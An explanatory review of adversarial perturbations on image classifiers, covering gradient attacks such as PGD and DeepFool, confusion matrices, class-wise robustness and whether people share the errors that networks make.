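# Adversarial perturbations and human perception: do people share the confusions that attacks exploit?

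## Adversarial perturbations, confusion matrices and the question about human vision

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed from a neural network, that makes the network give the wrong label while people still recognise the image correctly. The altered image often looks the same as the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and much of the work since then has treated it as a security problem. It also matters to the science of vision, because researchers use the same kind of network to model how people recognise objects. If a network labels a perturbed picture of a cat as a truck while people still see a cat, either the network relies on patterns that human vision ignores, or people also respond to those patterns, but too weakly to change their answer. Since 2018, researchers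 have shown people perturbed images to find out which explanation is right.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph reaches an image classifier as a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three of them, for red, green and blue, and each number lies between 0 and 255. The classifier combines these numbers through many layers, using weights that training on labelled images has set, and ends with one score per class. A last step, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

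pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of class i. Scores of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Any change to the image, even to the red value of one pixel, shifts these probabilities a little, as Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. An attack searches for many small changes that shift the probabilities in the same direction. If together they raise the truck score from 1 to 6 without changing the other scores, the probability of truck rises to about 87% and the label changes from cat to truck.

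Szegedy and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem. Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label, and they found one for every image they tried. They made AlexNet, which won the main image-recognition contest of 2012, label a random selection of pictures "ostrich" with an average change of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two levels out of 255. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, a computed change of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. With random noise about sixteen times as strong, the network still classified half the digits correctly, although a person could hardly read them.

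A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the slow search with a single calculation and produced the field's standard illustration, an altered photo of a panda that a network labels a gibbon. The change to each pixel was about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store. They attributed the weakness to the nearly linear way networks respond to their input, which lets tiny changes across thousands of pixels add up to a large change in a label's score.

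### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that an attack may change any pixel's red, green or blue value. Under a budget of 8, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Many papers divide by 255 and write this budget as 8/255, or about 0.03. Other attacks limit the total change across the image, so their budgets cannot be compared directly with these.

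An attack may be targeted or untargeted. In an example from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a targeted attack on an image of a cat succeeds only if the network labels it, say, a dog, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the label is anything other than cat. Targeted attacks are more informative for comparisons with people, since the target label predicts which mistake an observer should make.

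An attacker with full access to a network's weights can calculate how each pixel affects each score. Without that access, the attacker can compute a perturbation on a different network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the intended one. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on images of digits. Perturbations computed on one small network caused 26.2% errors in a network with different layer sizes and the same training images, and 5.9% in a network trained on a separate set of images. Random noise of similar strength caused under 3%. When they scaled the perturbations up to a strength of 0.1, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that strength still caused under 3%. Attacks on human observers have to rely on transfer, because nobody can calculate how each pixel affects a person's answer.

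The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part maximises the loss L (the penalty for a wrong answer) on image x with true label y, over all perturbations δ in the allowed set S. The outer part adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise the average of this worst-case loss. In an early test by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut a digit classifier's error rate on perturbed images from 89.4% to 17.9%. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still describes the method as one of the most widely used defences.

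Researchers call the result a robust network, but the robustness is partial. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four high-performing robust networks, all trained with a budget of 4. They correctly classify 71.0% to 79.7% of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Under a strong attack at the same budget, their accuracy falls to between 42.2% and 62.3%.

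### Reading errors from a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix shows which classes a classifier mistakes for which others, while an error rate shows only how often it fails. Each row is a true class, each column is the class that the network or person reported, and each cell gives how often that answer occurred. Correct answers lie on the diagonal. Dividing every count by its row total, as Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) do in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, makes the rows comparable when some classes have more pictures than others. The matrix need not be symmetrical, because a system may mistake dogs for cats more often than cats for dogs.

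Suppose an attacker perturbs every cat picture toward truck and leaves the dogs and trucks alone. The figures below are percentages, invented for illustration. The network's answers might look like this:

| True class | Reported cat | Reported dog | Reported truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (perturbed) | 4 | 3 | 93 |
| Dog | 5 | 94 | 1 |
| Truck | 1 | 1 | 98 |

People looking at the same pictures might answer as follows:

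| True class | Reported cat | Reported dog | Reported truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (perturbed) | 96 | 3 | 1 |
| Dog | 3 | 96 | 1 |
| Truck | 0 | 1 | 99 |

The network now labels nearly all the cat images as trucks, while people still label them as cats, so people do not share its confusion. A shared confusion could be subtler. If the human cat row read 85, 3 and 12, people would still be right most of the time, but their mistakes would lean toward truck, a class that hardly anyone confuses with a cat. If it read 85, 12 and 3, that would mean the perturbation had made the picture harder to recognise, and people had fallen back on the animal that looks most like a cat. Human accuracy is 85% in both cases, so a drop in accuracy cannot by itself establish that people share the network's confusion.

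Early human data fit the pattern in which people don't share the model's confusions. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes a test in which 349 people viewed original and perturbed digits online. When the distortion was under about 14%, participants named 90% of the digits correctly, only slightly fewer than with unaltered ones. Above that level, they named 71% correctly. At 90% accuracy, most human answers fall on the diagonal of the confusion matrix, but the score doesn't show what people answered the other 10% of the time.

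To fill in a human matrix, experimenters generally use a forced choice, in which the observer must pick one of a fixed set of answers. Guessing then gives a known chance level, 50% with two options and 6.25% with sixteen. The method can detect weak effects because observers who feel that they are guessing may still pick the attacker's target more often than chance. But observers who see something that isn't among the options can't report it, a limitation that Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any network could predict their answers. Researchers estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, from how well people's answers predict each other's.

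### Whether people can have adversarial examples at all

Under some popular definitions, no image could be an adversarial example for people, whatever an experiment showed. One definition requires a classifier to disagree with human judgment, which human judgment itself cannot do. Another requires the perturbation to be invisible, but a perturbation that changes what a person takes the image to be also changes what that person perceives. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reject both definitions for this reason and adopt an older one, that an adversarial example is an input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues use the same definition, though they note that the literature has no consistent one.

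Whether a network has made a mistake depends on what the correct answer is. For some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, the correct answer does not depend on human judgment. The correct label for a perturbed photograph is harder to establish, because the image no longer records a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues use the label that people gave the clean original, and assume that a small perturbation does not change the true class. This assumption is reasonable when people with unlimited time still give the original label, but it can fail even with standard attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attack methods produce some images that people also mislabel. Scoring against the original label can then count a network's answer as wrong even when people would give the same answer.

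Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, propose a much stricter standard. They argue that networks are vulnerable on practically any image and toward practically any class, so a convincing human case would have to be equally general. Their example is a photograph of bananas with a perturbation limited to 0.01, about two and a half levels out of 255. A standard network labels the perturbed bananas a crocodile. They conjecture that no perturbation of that size could make a person do the same, though they would love to be proved wrong.

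The conjecture is plausible, because turning any picture into any class for a human viewer would take enormous control over what that viewer sees. It leaves open whether people share the network's confusions, since that requires only that their errors on the perturbed images lean toward the same wrong class as the network's.

### Seeing a perturbation, leaning toward its target, and changing the answer

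Arguments about human vision and adversarial images often conflate three questions that need separate tests: whether people see the perturbation, whether it biases their choice, and whether it changes what they say the image shows.

Whether people can see a perturbation depends heavily on its budget. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022), 50 observers tried to tell perturbed images from clean ones at a budget of 1 and were right 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) also reports poor detection at small budgets, but concludes that perturbations of 8 may already be too easy to notice. The budget is only a rough guide to visibility. *RAID* (2025), a collection of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, scores each image's similarity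 to its original, with 1 meaning identical. The average falls from 0.85 at a budget of 8 to 0.47 at 32, but scores vary widely between images, and the paper declines to call even the mildest set imperceptible.

A perturbation can bias people who would never give the wrong label. Veerabadran and colleagues distinguish the predominant signal in a perturbed image, which comes from the original object, from the subordinate signal, which comes from the perturbation. People ordinarily answer according to the predominant signal, while the subordinate signal determines the network's label. To test whether people register the subordinate signal at all, an experimenter has to neutralise the predominant one, for example by showing two differently perturbed copies of the same photograph and asking which looks more like a cat. Both copies contain the same object, so only the perturbations can influence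 which one people choose.

The strongest effect is a changed answer, where a person with time to look names a different object. People can notice a perturbation without changing their answer. Gilmer and colleagues describe pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match and crop or re-film the video to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers notice the changes but still see the same match. A person's answer can also change without anyone noticing a perturbation, since a viewer who has never seen the original may take the picture for something else.

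### Shared, networks only, or model-specific

Where a confusion belongs depends on who else makes it. With a cat perturbed toward truck on one network, the possibilities are these:

| Case | Attacked network | Other networks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by people and networks | Truck | Truck | Lean toward truck |
| Shared among networks only | Truck | Truck | Cat, with no lean toward truck |
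| Model-specific | Truck | Cat | Cat |

Transfer between networks rules out the model-specific case but not the other two. The second network must also choose the same wrong class as the first, because if it calls the cat a frog instead, it has made a different error. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on digits. When a deep network and a much simpler linear classifier both got a perturbed digit wrong, the linear classifier gave the deep network's wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For a classifier of a very different design, the figure was 54.3%. Picking evenly among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%, so these models shared many of their confusions. Tests on networks alone can't show whether people share them too.

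One set of images can also mix model-specific confusions with ones that people share. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two labels. The targeted networks matched people's choices only at chance level. Networks not used to make the pictures did better, which suggests that much of the effect was specific to the targeted networks. But they still agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another.

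## How an attack moves an image from its true class to a wrong one

An attacker who has a network's weights can change the label it gives an image. The attacker calculates which way to nudge each pixel to make the network's answer worse, makes the nudge, and repeats the process, keeping the total change within the budget. The network's response to those nudges also determines which wrong class the image ends up in, and so whether the error looks like one a person might make.

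### The steps of a gradient attack

The attack needs a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability the network gives the true class y. If the network gives a dog image a 73% probability of being a dog, the loss is about 0.3. If the probability falls to 5%, the loss rises to 3.0.

The attacker then calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each colour value of each pixel, the gradient gives how fast the loss would change if that value increased slightly. The attack adjusts the image to increase the loss and keeps the weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the same loss.

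Under a per-pixel budget, every value may move equally far, so only the sign of each entry matters. The attack raises every value whose entry is positive by a fixed amount, α, and lowers every value whose entry is negative by the same amount. Some values may now lie outside the budget, and a last operation, the projection, moves them back to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8 and steps of 3, a red value of 120 might go to 123, then 126, then 129, which the projection cuts to 128. Mądry and colleagues write the whole step as

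xᵗ⁺¹ = Π [ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, ∇ₓL is the gradient and Π is the projection. The method is known as projected gradient descent, or PGD. The single calculation that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced amounts to one step of size ε. Smaller repeated steps usually work better because networks are not exactly linear, so the best direction changes as the image moves.

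Some attacks run for a fixed number of steps, and others stop as soon as the label changes. An attack that stops early leaves the image just across the boundary between two classes, where the network scores the wrong label only slightly above the correct one. One that continues can produce a high-confidence error. Researchers also restart the attack from random points within the perturbation budget, in case one run gets stuck. When Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several images, they found many different perturbations for each image, with very similar losses.

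A targeted attack follows the same procedure, except that it replaces the true class in the loss with the chosen wrong class and takes steps that lower the loss.

### Which wrong class is nearest

For a network whose scores are linear in the pixels, the budget needed to reach each wrong class has an exact formula. Let the score of class j be z(j) = w(j)·x + b(j), where w(j) holds one weight per colour value and b(j) is a constant. The image changes from its true class y to class j when the gap z(y) − z(j) falls to zero. Moving one colour value by ε can close the gap by at most ε times the absolute difference between the two classes' weights for that value. The best perturbation does this everywhere at once, and the sum of those absolute differences is the L1 norm of w(j) − w(y). The attack therefore reaches class j at a budget of

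ε(j) = ( z(y) − z(j) ) / ‖w(j) − w(y)‖₁

and the nearest wrong class is the one with the smallest ε(j). Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, derive this rule along with versions for other kinds of budget.

Take an invented example in which a dog image scores 5 for dog, 4 for cat and 0 for truck, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

| Wrong class | Score gap | L1 norm of weight difference | Budget needed |
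|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 50 | 0.02 |
| Truck | 5 | 500 | 0.01 |

Cat was the runner-up on the clean image of a dog, but changing the label to truck takes a perturbation only half as large as changing it to cat. The gap between the dog and truck scores is five times as large as the gap between dog and cat, but it responds ten times as strongly to a coordinated change in the pixels. At any budget between 0.01 and 0.02, truck is the only wrong label an attack could produce, although people don't mistake dogs for trucks.

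Which class is nearest also depends on how the change to the image is measured. If the budget limits the straight-line (L2) distance between the original and altered images, the divisor becomes the L2 norm of the weight difference, which is much smaller when the difference is spread over many pixels. Suppose the truck difference is spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32 image, while the cat difference is confined to four of them. The L2 distances are then about 0.55 for truck and 0.04 for cat, so cat is nearer.

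Deep networks aren't linear, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the network as linear around the current image, using the gradients of the class scores as weights. They step toward the class that is nearest under this approximation, then repeat the process from the new image. In their opening illustration, this changes the network's label for an image from whale to turtle. The procedure is greedy, so it may miss the smallest perturbation, but on two networks for small colour images, the changes it found were on average roughly four to five times smaller than those of the one-step method.

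An ordinary untargeted attack can miss the nearest class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss sums a direction for each wrong class, weighted by that class's current probability. In the dog example, the probabilities are about 27% for cat and 0.5% for truck. Multiplying them by the L1 norms gives a pull of about 13 toward cat and 2.5 toward truck. With a budget of 0.015, the attack may move only toward cat and fall short, so the image seems safe even though truck is within reach. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by attacking each wrong class in turn. This method reduced the accuracy of a robust network released by Mądry's group to 44.03%, compared with the 46% reported in that group's original paper.

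### Class pairs on handwritten digits

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* is an early attempt to measure how hard it is to move between particular classes, using handwritten digits. At each step, its attack selects the pair of pixels that most raises the target class's score while lowering the others, and sets both to full intensity. It stops when the label changes or 14.5% of the pixels have been altered. The paper's "distortion" figures therefore measure the share of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes, and can't be converted into a per-pixel budget.

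Starting with one example of each digit, the attack succeeded for all 90 pairs of source and target class. The researchers then perturbed 30,000 digits toward each of the nine wrong classes. Of these 270,000 attempts, 97.1% succeeded, and the successful ones changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784.

Zeros, twos and eights were hard to turn into other digits, while ones, sevens and nines were easy. Ones and sevens were the hardest targets to produce, and zeros, eights and nines were the easiest. Digit pairs with low success rates also needed more distortion, and the paper combines the two measures into a "hardness" score for each pair.

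Visual similarity can't fully explain this pattern. A one is as similar to an eight as an eight is to a one, yet ones were easy to leave and hard to reach. Part of the reason may be that the attack could only add ink, which helps to make an eight but not to remove its loops. A version that erased ink succeeded in only 64.7% of attempts. The researchers found that the pairs differed mainly in how much distortion it took to leave the source class. After that, reaching the target took a similar amount of further change. They connect this with how confidently the network classified the original digit.

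### Unequal robustness across classes

Later work turned to robust networks, mostly with CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Its test set has 1,000 images of each class, so differences between the rows don't come from uneven class sizes.

Adversarial training protects some of these classes much better than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that error rates on clean images were similar across classes after ordinary training. After adversarial training, the network misclassified 32.8% of clean cat images and 82.4% of attacked ones, compared with averages of 15.5% and 56.4% across all classes.

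Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, tested four training methods against five attacks. Cat had the lowest accuracy and automobile the highest in all 20 combinations. Stronger attacks lowered accuracy further, mostly on the classes where it was already low. On a network trained with Mądry's method, replacing a one-step attack with PGD cut accuracy on cats from 41.5% to 25.3%, but on automobiles only from 81.2% to 71.6%. *WAT* (2023) reports that a network trained with TRADES, another popular method, averaged 46% accuracy under PGD and scored 23% on its weakest class.

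In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) compared 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks without attacking them. They used each network's confidence to calculate a lower bound on the L2 change needed to alter its label, then averaged the bound within each class. Cat was the weakest class in 13 networks and dog in the other four. The table shows their scores for the network with the highest published accuracy under attack, alongside the PGD results for Mądry's method.

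| Class | Accuracy under PGD, Tian and colleagues | Robustness score, Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63.8% | 0.528 |
| Automobile | 71.6% | 0.616 |
| Bird | 39.1% | 0.373 |
| Cat | 25.3% | 0.283 |
| Deer | 36.7% | 0.341 |
| Dog | 38.6% | 0.368 |
| Frog | 57.4% | 0.441 |
| Horse | 59.5% | 0.562 |
| Ship | 63.1% | 0.553 |
| Truck | 66.8% | 0.582 |

The two columns show different measurements from different networks, but the order of the classes is almost identical. Shah and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the data, mainly the similarity between cats and dogs, and not from any one training method.

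They also report that more robust networks have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes. This is true of the absolute gap, but a network whose scores are all close to zero cannot have a large one. Relative to the average score, less robust networks vary more across classes. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is between 0.105 and 0.142 for the five highest-scoring networks and between 0.192 and 0.327 for the five lowest-scoring ones.

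Researchers are still working on the imbalance. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) adds a training penalty based on the network's confusion matrix, which improved accuracy on the weakest class. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) splits CIFAR-10 into an easy half (airplane, automobile, horse, ship and truck) and a hard half (bird, cat, deer, dog and frog), and reports gains on both halves.

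### Are the weak classes also hard for people?

People share the networks' difficulty with cats. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, Ho-Phuoc (2018) had 60 students classify the clean test images, with six students to each image. They were right 93.91% of the time on average and did worst on cats, as did all five networks in the comparison. Many of the images that all six students got wrong seemed to involve confusions between cats and dogs or between deer and horses.

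The wrong classes that networks choose under attack match human confusions less closely than the classes that are easiest to attack do. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, averaged the confusion matrices of 19 robust networks under untargeted attack. A few pairs accounted for most of the errors, including cats with dogs and cars with trucks, roughly as one would expect of people. But the networks also confused planes with ships and deer with frogs or birds, and the researchers note that these pairs tend to share backgrounds. Tian and colleagues also suspected the background, and made the weakest class more robust by changing it.

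A class can be hard for everyone because its pictures are small, varied and similar to those of another class, so agreement on the weakest row is only modest evidence of a shared confusion. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) gives some sign of a closer link. The researchers collected about 51 human answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. Networks they trained on the full spread of answers, including the mistaken ones, resisted attacks better than networks trained on single labels.

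More direct evidence comes from asking people to classify the attacked images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* describes a network that kept 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack with a budget of 8. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 perturbed images that the network got wrong. By the team's criteria, the labelled class was no longer recognisable in 727 of them. In 39% of those, or roughly 280 images, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. The exact percentage is uncertain because there were only three human raters, all from the research team. Still, the result shows that an attack on a very robust network can produce a confusion that people share.

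### Do attacks target the errors that only networks make?

In the objective that Mądry and colleagues use, human judgment enters only through the true label, which people supplied, and the set of permitted perturbations, which the researchers chose as a rough stand-in for images that look alike. Within that set, the objective does not depend on whether a perturbation changes people's answers. Nothing in the procedure therefore targets the confusions that only networks make, even though the best-known adversarial images fool networks and not people.

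The mismatch with human vision follows from where the network's boundaries lie and how small the budget is. In the dog example, a change of 0.01 moves the image across the boundary between dog and truck because of the network's weights, which reflect patterns that Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found the network also uses for its correct answers. The same change is usually too small to alter what people say they see. The attack would be considered equally successful if it did alter their answer.

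Untargeted attacks mostly move images into look-alike classes, the opposite of what we would expect if attacks favored errors that people never make. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied 289,244 perturbed images that transferred between networks, counting any wrong answer as a success. In 71% of cases, the wrong answer was among the five classes ranked highest for the clean image. Perturbed pictures of dogs and their relatives stayed within that group 84.6% of the time, although it holds only 13% of ImageNet's classes. For cats and their relatives, the figure was 51.3%, although that group holds only about 1% of the classes. Many people would struggle with the same distinctions between breeds, though the study didn't test people.

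Robust networks follow the same pattern. Tian and colleagues found that attacks on images from STL-10, whose classes are much like those of CIFAR-10, almost never turned a dog into a truck. The invented example therefore shows an error that a network's geometry allows but that seems to be rare in robust networks under untargeted attack.

Attackers generally have to aim for stranger errors to get them. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) notes that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce "uninteresting" mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. It introduces an attack aimed at the class the network considers least likely, so that the network might label a dog an airplane. The errors in such a test look so inhuman because of the chosen target, but they also show that the network can be pushed to so distant a class.

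For this reason, results from targeted attacks depend heavily on how the experimenter picks the target. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) distinguishes three cases. In the average case, the attacker picks a wrong class at random. In the other two, the attacker tries every wrong class and reports either the easiest (the best case) or the hardest (the worst case). The easiest corresponds to the nearest class in the derivation above, so a confusion matrix built from best-case attacks shows the network's closest boundaries. Random targets spread the attempts evenly across the matrix's columns in advance, so the useful information is how often the attack reaches each target and how large a change it needs.

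Even an untargeted attack's confusion matrix partly depends on the search method. Schwinn and colleagues added random noise to the network's scores during the attack so that the search would cover more of the wrong classes. This lowered one network's accuracy under attack from 18.13% to 7.54%, so the attack without noise had missed errors that were within the perturbation budget. A cell in the matrix may therefore be empty only because the search didn't cover that error. Searching deliberately for errors that people don't make would require a different objective, with a term for human judgment or for a second model that approximates it.

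## How far people and networks make the same mistakes on unperturbed and naturally distorted images

To interpret the errors that networks make under attack, we need to know how their ordinary errors compare with people's. If networks already make mistakes on ordinary photographs that people don't make, an attack may only bring out an existing difference. The comparison is difficult on clear photographs because people and current networks both make few mistakes on them. Most experiments therefore blur the images, add noise or lower the contrast until both begin to make mistakes.

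### Comparing whole confusion matrices

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) showed people photographs for 200 milliseconds, each followed by a patterned image (a mask) meant to cut short further visual processing. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 categories. Three networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, classified photographs from the same pool with the same kinds of distortion.

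The researchers then subtracted the network's confusion matrix from the human one, cell by cell, to get a "confusion difference matrix", and tested which differences were too large to attribute to chance. For colour photographs of cats, for example, people clicked "cat" in 93 of 120 trials (77.5%), while VGG-16 gave that answer 96.8% of the time. The test calculates how likely a result like 93 out of 120 would be if people's true rate were also 96.8%. The matrix has 272 cells (16 classes by 17 possible responses, counting a failure to respond), and some would look significant by chance alone, so the researchers set the threshold for each cell at 5% divided by 272, or about 0.02%.

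On clear colour photographs, most cells of the confusion matrices did not differ significantly between people and networks. VGG-16 was more accurate than people for many classes, and the typical mistakes differed somewhat. People mostly confused animals, labelling 11.7% of cats as dogs, while the networks often confused cars and trucks.

Noise made the mistakes of people and networks less alike. Networks fail at much lower noise levels than people do, so a comparison at equal noise would mainly show that networks make more errors. The researchers instead compared them at equal accuracy, at about 80%, 46% and 17%. AlexNet fell to about 46% with less than a fifth of the noise that people needed. The human and network confusion matrices were still similar at 80% accuracy, but differed substantially at 46% and 17%.

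Much of the difference arose because each network gave the same answer for most images. At a noise level where people still named 46% of the images correctly, AlexNet labelled 92% of them "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 labelled 62.5% of them "dog". People still spread their answers over all 16 categories. The most frequent answer varied between networks and between types of distortion, so these errors seem more specific to each model than common to all networks. The human results in the noise experiment come from only five observers, one of whom was a member of the research team.

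Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, compared people and networks using a single number. They chose ten dog breeds that would be easy to confuse and recruited 15 people online. Each participant studied labelled examples and then classified blurred or noisy pictures, starting with the strongest distortion and seeing a milder version only after a wrong answer. Three networks went through the same procedure.

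The researchers removed the diagonal from each confusion matrix and correlated the remaining 90 cells for people with those for each network. Two observers who are mostly right both have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so including the diagonal would produce a high correlation even if their mistakes had nothing in common. Without it, people's mistakes generally did not correlate significantly with the networks' mistakes.

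The networks trained only on clear images again put most of the heavily distorted pictures into one or two classes. Dodge and Karam liken this to a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that pushes almost any image toward the same label. This alone would keep the correlation between the networks' errors and people's low, so networks given further training on blurred or noisy images, which did this less, are a fairer test. Their errors did not generally correlate with people's either. This is still weak evidence of a difference, because there were only ten test images per breed for each kind of distortion, and people made so few mistakes on the mildly distorted ones that Dodge and Karam warn against relying on the correlation there.

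### Error consistency

Two observers can have identical confusion matrices without making a mistake on the same image. Suppose each mislabels 10 of 100 cat images as dogs. Their matrices match whether they mislabeled the same ten images or two entirely different sets of ten.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore compare errors image by image. Their measure, error consistency, uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

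κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what their accuracies, p₁ and p₂, would produce if their errors were unrelated:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two observers are each right on 90% of images, by chance they would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. On 200 images, each observer would make 20 mistakes, and 5 of them would fall on the same images, compared with 2 expected by chance. Kappa would be 1 if all 20 fell on the same images, and slightly negative if none did.

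Error consistency records only whether each answer was right. If one observer calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a truck, their answers count as agreement when kappa is calculated. A high kappa therefore does not prove that the observers share a confusion, which also requires them to choose the same wrong class. A confusion matrix shows which wrong classes were chosen but does not identify the individual images.

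The measure also depends on accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time and a network that is right 60% of the time cannot have a kappa above 0.29, even if the network fails on every image that the person gets wrong. When both observers are nearly perfect, a single image can change kappa substantially. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) gives the example of two observers who each make only a couple of mistakes on about 100 images. One additional image that both get wrong raises their kappa from 0.49 to 0.66. Much of the evidence therefore comes from distorted images, and the baseline for clear photographs remains uncertain.

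### Networks agree with one another more than with people

In 2018, Rajalingham and colleagues compared networks with 1,472 people and five macaque monkeys, using over a million of their answers to 2,400 images of 24 objects. The networks confused broadly the same objects as the people and monkeys did, but failed to predict which individual images the people and monkeys found difficult. The study pooled many participants' answers before comparing them with a network's. Geirhos and colleagues note this in proposing error consistency, a measure that compares one observer with another.

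They tested 16 convolutional networks, a type that builds up its answer from small local filters, on line drawings, silhouettes, ordinary photographs and "cue conflict" images. A cue conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system that was then among the best at predicting the activity of neurons. On 1,280 cue conflict images, the average error consistencies were as follows:

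| Pair | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S's brain-inspired design did not make its errors more like people's. Its errors were slightly less consistent with people's than those of the much older AlexNet, and highly consistent with those of an ordinary network. The highest error consistency in the study, 0.793, was between two networks with different designs and very different numbers of layers. Accuracy on ImageNet didn't predict consistency with people on cue conflict images or line drawings. More accurate networks were more consistent with people on silhouettes but less consistent on ordinary photographs.

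*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that, even with no attacker involved, networks tend to repeat the mistakes of other networks, while people make different ones. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022), children made errors on the same noisy images as adults, while networks made errors on different ones. Long experience of looking at pictures therefore doesn't seem to explain why people err on the same images.

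The transfer of attacks between two networks may therefore need no special explanation. Networks that fail on the same ordinary images plausibly rely on similar patterns, so a perturbation that disrupts those patterns in one network should also disrupt them in the other.

### Did better networks close the gap?

By 2021, networks showed signs of converging with people. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 90 people on 17 sets of altered images and found that the best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of them. Networks trained on much larger image collections also tended to make more human-like errors, though people still agreed with one another more than with any network.

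Generative classifiers, which reuse a model built to produce pictures from text, seemed to narrow the gap further. To classify an image, researchers add noise to it, have the model remove the noise once for each candidate label, and choose the label that gives the best reconstruction. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos reported in 2024 that such classifiers matched human errors better than earlier models had. On cue conflict images, a classifier built on Google's Imagen model chose shape over texture in 99% of the cases where it chose either, which is close to the human rate and far above that of standard convolutional networks.

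The accuracy gap on distorted images has since largely disappeared, at least for the best models. LAION-C, a benchmark published in 2025, uses six distortions designed to be unlike anything in the web collections on which recent models train. Those collections are full of blurred and compressed pictures, so blur and compression no longer test how models handle unfamiliar distortions. LAION-C was difficult for many current models, but the best matched or outperformed the best human observers in a laboratory test. Now that models can match people's accuracy on unfamiliar distortions, it is more important to ask which mistakes remain.

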